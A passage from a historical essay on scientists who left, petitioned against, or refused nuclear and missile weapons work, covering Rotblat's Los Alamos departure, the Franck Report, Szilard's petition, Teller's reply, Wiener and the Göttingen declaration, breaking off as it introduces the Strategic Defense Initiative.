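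De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless, but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. He had packed his research notes and letters in a box, which Chadwick helped him put on the train from Washington to New York. When he got to New York the box was missing, and he never saw it again.

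### How reliable is the account?

Rotblat didn't want to discuss any of this for a long time. He told Sherwin that he wrote the essay only because John Holdren, of the *Bulletin*'s editorial board, agreed to do something for him in exchange. After forty years, he may have tidied the story without meaning to. He also cautioned that the essay left out "personal elements" that might matter, a warning Alex Wellerstein (2012) discusses in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*.

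Some of Rotblat's account can be checked against records from 1944. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris reported that the general's appointment book shows two trips to Los Alamos that March, so the dinner could have happened when Rotblat said it did. But Rotblat told Sherwin that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January, and the book shows that he was in Groves's Washington office on 25 February, before he went west. The error is small, but it suggests some caution about his other dates.

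The wording of Groves's remark also changed. Subduing the Soviets is "the real purpose" of the bomb in the essay, but "one purpose" in the Sherwin interview. If the bomb had several purposes, the main one could still have been deterring Hitler. Rotblat admitted that he didn't remember the exact words. His own account is the only evidence for the remark, though he thought he might have mentioned it to one colleague. Wellerstein finds it plausible that Groves said something like it, but also a little "too perfect".

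The date of Chadwick's news is a more serious problem. Rotblat insisted that he heard it in October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because he believed nobody really knew the state of the German project until Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found direct evidence later that year. Rotblat answered that there had been earlier intelligence and that Chadwick heard things before other people did. Norris dates Groves's own conviction to the end of November or the beginning of December.

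A difference of a few weeks matters mainly because Brown has argued that Rotblat was pushed out. Wellerstein heard him make the argument at a meeting in 2012. Groves had reluctantly allowed some French scientists to work on the project in Canada. After the Allies freed France, these scientists wanted to go home and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves feared they would take secrets with them, and a diplomatic row followed in December 1944. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

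If Chadwick brought the news in October, Rotblat had asked to leave well before the row, which can at most have hastened his departure. If the news came from Alsos, the request and the row were perhaps only days apart. In that case, Chadwick might have had his own reasons for passing on the news, or for not arguing very hard. This is speculation, and it contradicts Rotblat's memory that Chadwick was reluctant.

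Chadwick had another motive for letting him go. Brown quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" to British physics of having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where he could revive the department and organise the data that colleagues brought home from America. Brown's 2025 article calls the real circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay, "but no less noble", which seems fair. Brown's findings explain very well why Chadwick agreed, but they do little to explain why Rotblat asked. There may be more to come out, as *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his account.

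Concern for his wife, Tola, may also have played a part. Rotblat told Sherwin that the cover story about her was "partly true". Her last letter had reached him in December 1939, or not long after. In March 1945, back in England, he learned from a brother-in-law that the Nazis had murdered Tola and her mother at the Belzec extermination camp, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He must have wanted to look for her throughout his time at Los Alamos, so that wish alone doesn't explain why he left when he did, although Germany's retreat in 1944 would have made a search seem more possible.

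Rotblat therefore probably had several reasons to go. The others don't make his moral reason insincere, but they would have made it easier for him to act on his condition for leaving than it would have been for a man whose family, friends and prospects were all in Los Alamos.

In a 2005 article, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reprinted, Rotblat called himself the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Holdren (2005) agreed in *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat in *Science*. Patrick Marnham points out in *Shadow of the Bomb* that at least two leading physicists, Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to have anything to do with the bomb, but they never joined the project.

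Rotblat's is the only such resignation we know of from these accounts, but there may have been others. The official explanation for his departure was personal, and it stood for decades. If security officers gave anyone else the same order, that person would also appear in the records as somebody with family worries.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat couldn't ask his colleagues why they were staying once he had announced that he was leaving, so he relied on conversations from before then and long after. The most common reason he heard was curiosity. People had spent years on calculations and wanted to see whether the bomb would work before joining the debate about its use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers if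 they said so alone.

Rotblat thought that scientists with a social conscience were a minority. He wrote that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This was his impression of people who had disagreed with him, and he may have been unfair to some of them. In his 2001 Physics Today article, *The Early Days of Pugwash*, he put it more gently and blamed "inertia".

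Rotblat gave less weight to the simpler explanation that most of his colleagues didn't know what he knew. Norris says that Groves tried to limit news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working. Rotblat had an unusual source in Chadwick, who had once asked him to work out whether some strange German constructions on the Channel coast could be for firing radioactive material at London. Rotblat concluded that the Germans couldn't make enough of it. A colleague without such a friend might have had the same unwritten condition for leaving and not known that it had been met.

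After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, fear of a German bomb was no longer an excuse for staying, and the first test was still two months away.

The physicist Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, had also joined because of the German danger. In a 1981 television interview, transcribed in CosmoLearning's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), he said that once he had decided to do the work, he kept trying to make the project succeed. The work was hard and absorbing, and everyone did it together. When Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider. He later thought this was immoral because he had failed "to remember the reason" he had given for doing it.

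None of Rotblat's categories covers the failure Feynman admitted, because someone who stays out of curiosity, or to save soldiers' lives, has at least noticed that there is a choice. Germany's surrender gave Feynman a trigger as clear as Rotblat's, and it was public knowledge. But he had no habit or appointment that would have made him compare his present work with his original reason for doing it. A diary note to make that comparison when Germany surrendered might have been enough.

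Robert Wilson, a former pacifist, led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he recalled putting up notices some time between January and April 1945 for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security staff. Wilson said it was none of their business, held the meeting and invited Oppenheimer, who came. About twenty people argued about why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

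Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the conference to set up the United Nations would soon meet in San Francisco. The group's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The nations there would be designing the future peace.
2. If they did so without knowing that atomic bombs were possible, they would design it badly.
3. The military would probably try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically.
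4. Therefore the laboratory should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, ideally before the United Nations took shape.

The third step of the argument was a reasonable guess about the army, and anyone who took Bohr's worries about an arms race seriously might want the public to know. But the argument's deadline was the conference, which opened on 25 April 1945 and ended before the first test in July. By the argument's own logic, the group should have met again in the summer to ask whether it still held, but Wilson doesn't mention a second meeting.

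In 1982, Wilson called the conclusion a "rationalization". After the war he returned to his pacifism and refused to work on secret projects. He had done what Feynman failed to do, but he still stayed. When the first reason lapsed, a gifted and persuasive director supplied a second, and everyone in the room had spent about two years building the bomb. I doubt many of them would have moved to the desert in 1943 to inform a diplomatic conference, but it is much easier to accept a new reason for continuing work than to accept the same reason for starting it.

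Nobody at that meeting could cite Rotblat's example. He had left the same group weeks or months earlier because he could no longer answer the question they were discussing, but de Silva's order left them thinking he had gone home out of worry for his wife. The truth might not have changed any minds, but it would have shown them that leaving was possible and that a colleague they respected had thought the original reason for the work was gone.

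When Sherwin asked Rotblat what had made him different, Rotblat first said that people in any large group react differently to the same events, and somebody has to be at the end of the spectrum. He also felt a special responsibility because he had begun the work in Liverpool on his own initiative, while most of the others had accepted an invitation. His months of agonising in 1939 probably also made it easier for him to leave. He had needed an argument to overcome his scruples, so he knew exactly what it was and could tell when it failed.

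His circumstances also made leaving easier. He had a post to return to in Liverpool, under a superior who wanted him there, and he had never planned to settle in America. The colleagues who feared for their careers had more to lose. But he had already shown that he would make a real sacrifice for a principle when he let the team sail without him rather than give up his citizenship.

### What the departure changed

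Rotblat's departure changed almost nothing at the time. Work at Los Alamos went on at the same pace, and he learned about the bombing of Hiroshima from the radio. Because he had been ordered to keep silent, his example could not influence others.

Rotblat kept working in nuclear physics after he left. He ran the Liverpool department until Chadwick came home, and helped to plan a large new accelerator there. Wellerstein, summarising Brown, says that for some years Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would go on to work on Britain's own atomic programme. He didn't take up his post as a medical physicist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London until 1950, though the essay moves quickly from Los Alamos to his later career in medicine. Brown dates his decision to campaign against nuclear weapons to the weeks after Hiroshima, when Rotblat was also grieving for Tola.

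Rotblat came to think that his reason for joining had been wrong from the start. *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), a study of his life and work, reports that he decided Hitler would have used an atomic bomb whatever the consequences, so deterrence would have failed. He could use his unwritten condition to judge when the German threat had gone, but not whether building a bomb had been a sensible answer to it.

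Rotblat's public influence began after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954 and fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat. He analysed data on the dust and found that the bomb was far dirtier than the American authorities had admitted. He shared this with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom he had met through a BBC programme about the test. The following year Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, and Rotblat was one of its eleven signatories. Russell asked him to chair the press conference because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions.

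In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Rotblat had helped write the agenda, and he spent much of the rest of his life organising the conferences that followed. The 2009 study credits the conferences with contributing to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the 1972 treaties on biological weapons and missile defences. It is difficult to say how much they contributed, because the meetings were private and governments had many other reasons to negotiate.

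Leaving Los Alamos probably didn't make all this possible. According to Wellerstein, the story of the resignation was not on the public record until 1985, so it can't have given Rotblat much authority with the public in 1955 or 1957. Russell needed someone who had worked on the bomb. Several people who stayed on the project were also at Pugwash, including Victor Weisskopf, who had attended Wilson's meeting in 1945, and Leo Szilard, who had petitioned against using the bomb from inside the project.

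Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The citation, quoted in Physics World's *Joseph Rotblat dies* (2005), honours their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms and eventually eliminate them, and does not mention his resignation. By then, his 1985 essay about leaving the project had made him the standard example of a scientist who quit. He was less sure of himself than his admirers were, and wrote in the essay that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave any differently in a similar situation.

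## What did the atomic scientists who stayed and petitioned achieve?

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without being able to say why. In the summer after he left, scientists at the project's other sites kept their jobs and tried to influence how the United States would use the bomb. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, counted 168 people who signed petitions, reports or letters on the subject, including a few who favoured using the bomb at once. The signers had no known effect on the decision to bomb Japan, though some later helped bring atomic energy under civilian control.

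### Franck's condition on joining

James Franck, a German physicist with a Nobel Prize, had already resigned from one job on principle. In April 1933 the Nazi government barred Jews from public posts, including university chairs, but exempted veterans of the First World War. Franck had won the Iron Cross as a soldier in the war and could have kept his chair at Göttingen. Rice and Jortner (2010) write in *James Franck* that he resigned publicly rather than dismiss Jewish colleagues and students.

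After Pearl Harbor, the physicist Arthur Compton took charge of the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, which worked out how to produce plutonium. He asked Franck to head its chemistry division. Franck accepted on the condition that, if nobody else had built a bomb first, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of policymaking when it was ready. *James Franck* (von Hippel, 2010), written by Franck's grandson, takes this account from Alice Kimball Smith's history of the scientists' movement.

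This was a condition on joining, like Joe Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic about public writing. It was quite precise, with an observable trigger, and the exception for a rival's bomb shows that Franck had thought about when his advice would no longer matter. But it gave him only a right to speak, not terms for leaving, and in von Hippel's account it included no penalty if the government refused to listen.

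### The Franck Report

By 1945 the Met Lab had finished most of its work, and its scientists had time to think about what would follow. In early June Compton appointed six panels to consider the future of atomic energy. Franck chaired the seven-member panel on social and political questions, which included the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physicist Leo Szilard. Their colleague Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report, and the panel finished it on 11 June.

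In outline, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argue as follows:

1. Other countries know the basic physics and can find uranium, so the American monopoly will last only a few years.
2. A bigger stockpile will not keep the United States safe in an arms race, because its people and industry are crowded into a few cities that a surprise attack could destroy.
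3. Safety therefore depends on an international agreement, which requires trust.
4. If the United States drops the bomb on Japan without warning, few countries will trust it when it proposes a ban.
5. If an agreement is impossible anyway, the United States should put off the start of the race to extend its lead, so it should not reveal the weapon early.
6. Either way, an early, unannounced attack on Japan is a mistake.

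The Franck Report is famous for proposing a demonstration of the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. But it proposed this only if effective international control of nuclear weapons seemed possible, and warned that otherwise even a demonstration might come too soon.

Franck and his colleagues did not rule out using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. Kirstein is mostly right to describe their case as tactical rather than ethical. They compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled and not used, and cited polls in which Americans opposed using gas even to shorten the war. They also explained why scientists who had started the project were now reluctant to see the bomb used. They wrote that they had hurried because they feared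 a German bomb, and a military censor inked out the next sentence. Rotblat had joined the project out of the same fear.

The scientists' forecast was partly right. They expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. But they were badly wrong to expect rivals to draw level within eight or ten years. According to von Hippel, the Soviet stockpile was still about a tenth the size of the American one in 1956.

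Franck and Compton took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Von Hippel writes that Stimson was out of town, but according to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told them he was. They left the report with an assistant. Compton added a cover note objecting that the report neglected the lives that using the bomb would probably save.

This seems to have met Franck's condition only in part. Compton had let him write down his views and had travelled with him to deliver them. Compton had also suggested a demonstration on 31 May, at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired and which advised the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic matters. But Franck had asked to put his case to someone at the top, and he reached only an assistant. Two weeks later, Stimson's deputy on the committee told Stimson about the report in a memorandum that, as Kirstein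 points out, wrongly described it as opposing any use of the bomb against an enemy at that time.

By then the four physicists on the committee's scientific panel had told officials that they could not devise a demonstration that seemed likely to end the war. The four were Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In their reply, on 16 June, they also said that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

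This was a narrower question than Franck's. A demonstration could fail to make Japan surrender and still leave the United States in a better position to negotiate a ban. The panel touched on international prospects, saying it was closer to colleagues who thought immediate use would improve them. But Wellerstein (2012) observes in *Martian perspectives* that project scientists put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into working out how it might end the war without bloodshed. The panel therefore had no worked-out alternative to recommend.

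### Szilard's petition

Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. In early 1945 he arranged for Einstein to introduce him to Roosevelt, again by way of the earlier connection, but Roosevelt died before he and Szilard could meet. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard then took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to Truman. In July he turned to a petition.

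Szilard didn't expect the petition to work. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that however small the chance of influencing events, it mattered that many scientists go on record against using the bomb, on moral grounds, at that stage of the war. He wrote that people blamed individual Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who protested risked their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

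The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), is dated 3 July. Szilard described atomic bombs as mainly a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. He asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Earlier in the petition, he allowed that the United States might have to reconsider if it published its surrender terms and Japan still refused them.

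Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed an earlier version of the petition. Others objected to the wording, so Szilard rewrote it to broaden support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), came out on 17 July, the day after the first test in New Mexico. He replaced the passages about ruthlessness and the air raids with a warning that American cities would be in constant danger after the war if rival powers had uncontrolled bombs. He also wrote that the country's lead in atomic power obliged it to show restraint.

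He also moved the exception into the request itself. The signers now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If that happened, they asked him to make the decision himself in the light of the petition and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved".

Compton later claimed that the first draft had called for an outright ban and that opposition in the laboratory forced Szilard to retreat. Kirstein argues that the change was mainly in tone, because both versions allowed for using the bomb. He is right that both did, but the first draft's closing request left out this exception, so Compton's reading was careless but had some basis. The final text attracted 70 signatures, including Szilard's, only 11 more than the first.

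The condition in the final version was weaker than its reputation suggests. It did not require a demonstration or any mention of a new weapon. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" but did not refer to atomic bombs. Even without having read the petition, Truman could have claimed that the declaration met its first request. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough. They would then have been arguing about the word "detail", much as forum users argued about "severe or wilful" in Zac Hatfield-Dodds's line on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

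Most of the signers were little known. They included junior chemists, research assistants and a technician, though the physicist Eugene Wigner also signed. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

Wigner took the petition to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where scientists wrote their own versions. Eighteen people signed one that replaced Szilard's last paragraph with a demand for convincing warnings that a new weapon would be used if Japan refused to surrender. At least 67 signed another, including the chemist Howard Gest, who later traced the papers in the National Archives. Gest records in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that this second group wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power, and give Japan time to consider, before using it "without restriction". The army then stopped the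 petition from circulating, on the grounds that it implied a bomb was nearly ready.

Two Oak Ridge colleagues, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition. They accused Szilard of endangering the project's secrecy and claimed to share the feelings of people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. They predicted that the bomb would in time become an everyday weapon. Their complaint about secrecy had some merit, since every copy of the petition disclosed that the United States had atomic bombs. But so did most of the project's paperwork, and the people who received the petition already knew.

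### Why Teller refused to sign

Szilard hoped his friend Edward Teller would collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Teller declined in early July. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because what they were making was so terrible that no amount of protest would save their souls. He had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and did not claim to have done it out of duty.

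He gave two reasons for not protesting. First, he saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, so the only hope was to get rid of war. People would have to learn how terrible the next war would be, and using the bomb in combat might be the best way to teach them. Second, he thought scientists were not entitled to a say in the bomb's use just because they had happened to invent it. That decision belonged to the people as a whole, once the government lifted the secrecy.

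The second reason has an obvious gap, since the people didn't know the bombs existed and so could not have a say before the first ones fell. Szilard had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thought the project's staff had a greater duty to express an opinion because only they could form one.

Teller's letter also contains a quit condition. If Szilard could convince him that the moral objections were valid, he wrote, "I should quit working", though he hardly thought he would start protesting. (Wellerstein's transcription has "keep working", but Teller had just said that duty could keep him out of such work, so "quit" makes much better sense.) This was a very weak condition, since only a change in Teller's own mind could trigger it. Still, he saw a difficulty that the petitioners avoided, which is that someone who believes a project is about to do something very wrong needs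 a reason to keep working on it, and signing a petition does not provide that reason.

Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of his letter with a note saying he thought it mostly agreed with Oppenheimer's views. Decades later, Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. He said he was ashamed of having given in. The letter shows no reluctance, however, and Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that the two men may never have disagreed.

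Whatever Oppenheimer said to Teller, the petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. His position was awkward because three weeks earlier he had joined in advising the government to use the bomb, so he evidently thought that some scientists knew enough to have an opinion. He could have answered that the government had asked the panel for advice, but then other scientists could be heard only through the panel's four members, who had already rejected the alternative.

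### How the petition missed the president

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He wanted to protect the signers' names, so on 19 July he gave Compton the signed petition in a sealed envelope and asked that it be opened only by someone authorised to open the president's mail.

Compton passed the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them to General Groves on 25 July. Nichols recommended forwarding them to Truman with suitable comments. He thought this would help control scientists who had political ideas about the bomb and keep them within proper channels. He also assured Groves that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans.

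Groves kept the petitions for about a week. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still at the Potsdam conference and five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. In a 1946 memorandum, the Interim Committee's secretary, Gordon Arneson, wrote that nobody sent them on because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been free to give their views through the scientific panel. He described the petition as asking the United States not to use the bomb in that war, leaving out its central condition.

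After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition, but the army classified it again, and it stayed secret until 1958. An officer wrote to him that Groves was presumably worried that readers might infer dissension in the project.

### What the Chicago scientists wanted

While Szilard was finishing his petition, Compton had Farrington Daniels poll the Met Lab. Section chiefs showed five options to some of their staff, who each put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff, not counting two divisions that Daniels did not poll.

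| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
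| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, but one could also say that 87 percent accepted full use in the end, or that 85 percent rejected the option closest to what the government did.

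The meaning of the second row depends on how its 69 people understood "a military demonstration in Japan". Some may have imagined an explosion over an isolated naval base. Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing cities. One could even stretch it to cover Hiroshima, although Japan then had only three days before the second bomb.

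The poll is also a poor measure of support for Szilard. Daniels asked how the bomb should be used, and none of his options mentioned publishing surrender terms first, as Szilard wanted. The clearest result is that few people at the Met Lab wanted either to use the bomb without restraint or to rule it out.

### The case for using the bomb

Stimson defended the decision in a 1947 *Harper's Magazine* article that, according to Gest, others largely wrote. He had believed that the emperor and his military advisers would surrender only after a tremendous shock, and that such a shock would save many times more lives, Japanese and American, than it took. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough after such a terrible war.

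Compton shared the concern about lives. Like Teller, he also argued that the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect unless it saw the bomb used in war. Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos had used a similar argument to justify finishing the bomb.

The argument about lives depends on how else the war would have ended. Franck thought the bomb would probably not shorten it much. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, believed that the naval blockade had made a full invasion unnecessary. But Truman could reasonably ask what he was supposed to do instead of using the bomb, and the petitioners offered him very little help with that. Szilard did not discuss the blockade or suggest letting Japan keep its emperor, and he deliberately left out arguments of expediency because a short petition could not do them justice.

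Bard's case also suggests that the petition would have changed little even if it had reached Truman. Bard sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its recommendation to use the bomb without warning. He left his post on 1 July and got a meeting with Truman at the White House, where he argued against an invasion. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. Bard had the access that Franck had bargained for and Szilard never got, but it had no visible effect.

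### What the petitioners achieved

Nobody has shown that the report or the petitions delayed the bombing or changed a target. Even if they had done either, the arms race would probably still have followed. Von Hippel cites the historian David Holloway, who argues that no American action could have persuaded Stalin not to build a bomb. But Stalin did give his project much higher priority after Hiroshima, so restraint might have slowed the race, and the pessimistic half of Franck's argument depended only on slowing it.

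They had more influence after the war. Rabinowitch co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published the Franck Report in May 1946. Rice and Jortner credit Franck with an important background role in winning civilian control of atomic power in the United States, and Gest describes Szilard as one of the leaders of that effort. The petition itself could not have contributed much, because it was still secret. But writing and arguing about it had brought together people who had already formed their views when the public debate began. The scientists failed to get the international control that the Franck Report had treated as the only real protection.

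Some of the signers may have been punished for petitioning. The army drew up lists that sorted them into "important" and "not important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers went on working on weapons, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to. On the same day that Szilard assured colleagues they could protest without risking their liberty, Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser for information about Szilard's conduct (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*), but he found nothing he could use.

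Neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition threatened resignation. Like the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the petitioners did not say what they would do if the government ignored them. A threat from Chicago would have had little effect because the army no longer needed much from the Met Lab, which is also why scientists there had time to debate the bomb. The people who could still have delayed the bomb by walking out were at Los Alamos, and they were too busy finishing it to hold many meetings.

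Franck's condition on joining had the same flaw. He had arranged to be heard when the bomb was ready, when his refusal to continue would matter least. A hearing in 1943 would have given him more bargaining power, but he still feared a German bomb then and might not have wanted to bargain.

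## What happened when later scientists refused weapons work?

The atomic scientists who petitioned in 1945 asked for restraint but did not say they would stop working. Some later scientists refused to work on weapons and publicly explained why. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to share a paper with a researcher working on missiles. In 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists announced they would not help to make a bomb. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on missile defence, and thousands of academics pledged to take no money from the same programme. None of these refusals is known to have stopped a weapon, though some made official claims harder to believe. Most of those who refused were academics who could do so without losing their jobs.

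### Wiener's letter

Wiener, who taught at MIT, had done military research during the Second World War, including a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for a government committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

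Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki they could no longer treat this as innocent, because spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use the weapon. He also claimed that guided missiles had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. That was too sweeping, since armed forces later used them to shoot down aircraft and hit single buildings, but the view was understandable less than two years after German rockets stopped falling on London.

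Wiener knew he couldn't keep the paper from the company, which could ask the government for it. He called his protest "pro forma" and was glad the paper was hard to find, because this gave him a chance to raise the moral issue. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". He thought some of Wiener's critics had better logic, even though their morals were worse.

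Wiener also wrote in the letter that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This was only an expectation, and it would have been very hard to act on. In a letter written after Hiroshima, which the historian Sarah Bridger quotes in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011), Wiener admitted that he didn't know how to publish anything without making it available to "the strongest hands". Taken literally, his rule might have stopped him from publishing at all.

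Refusing one request probably did Wiener very little harm, as he already had a professorship and an international reputation. He gave up more by changing fields. Bridger writes that Wiener and a handful of others, including Leo Szilard, moved into areas such as biology and medicine that had less to do with weapons. Most physicists and chemists did not follow them. Missile development continued, and nothing suggests that Wiener's letter slowed it.

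### The Göttingen declaration

West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and began to rebuild its armed forces. Franz Josef Strauss, who became defence minister in October 1956, wanted them to have nuclear weapons. According to Robert Lorenz's book *Protest der Physiker*, Strauss thought the country would sink to the second or third rank without such weapons.

Several leading physicists already advised the government. According to *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?* (2007), Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, was a deputy chairman of its atomic commission, and Werner Heisenberg was a member. The physicists first tried to persuade Strauss in private. On 5 April 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly played down the danger of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. According to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, the physicists concluded that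 their private approach had failed. A week after Adenauer's remarks, eighteen of them published a declaration, written mainly by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker.

In the *Göttingen Declaration* (1957), Bopp, Born and colleagues explained that a single tactical weapon would have an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that hydrogen bombs could probably already wipe out the population of West Germany by spreading radioactivity. They accepted that mutual fear of hydrogen bombs was helping to keep the peace, but thought it unreliable in the long run. They did not feel competent to advise the great powers, but thought a small country would be safest if it gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily. Whatever the government decided, none of them would take part "in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons" (in translation), though they would continue to work on peaceful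 atomic energy.

This commitment is much better than Wiener's because it names three activities that an outsider could recognise and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the government. The signers also made it before anyone had asked them to build a bomb. Several of them, including Heisenberg, knew how such a request might come because they had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, which had frightened Joseph Rotblat into joining the Allied effort.

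But the government had little immediate need for the scientists' help with nuclear weapons. *Protest der Physiker* notes that Adenauer had already renounced manufacturing them in West Germany. Strauss confirmed this when he became atomic minister in 1955, while stressing that allies could still supply them. The United States could therefore arm West German forces without help from Hahn or Heisenberg. The refusal would have mattered more if the government had later tried to build its own bomb, and Strauss deliberately kept that possibility open by developing civilian nuclear energy. A week after the scientists' declaration, The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) interpreted it as a hint that they would not co-operate with a German bomb project.

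The declaration forced the government to respond and gave later protesters something to cite, according to Lorenz (2011) in *Protest of the physicists*, an English summary of the book. A national movement, "Fight against Atomic Death", followed, but Deutsche Welle reports that parliament still approved nuclear arms for West German forces within NATO in 1958. West Germany never built its own bomb. The scientists may have helped to make building one politically unattractive, but the government had renounced doing so before the declaration, and it later joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over Strauss's objections.

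Lorenz finds that all the signers gained prominence and reputation, and that moral responsibility was only one of several motives, alongside the politics of science. People hoping to expand civilian nuclear research would understandably want the public to see it as separate from bombs. This makes the signers' sacrifice look smaller, but what they said about tactical weapons is no less true.

### Parnas and the software that nobody could test

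In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. It was meant to lead to a computer-controlled system that would detect incoming missiles, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down.

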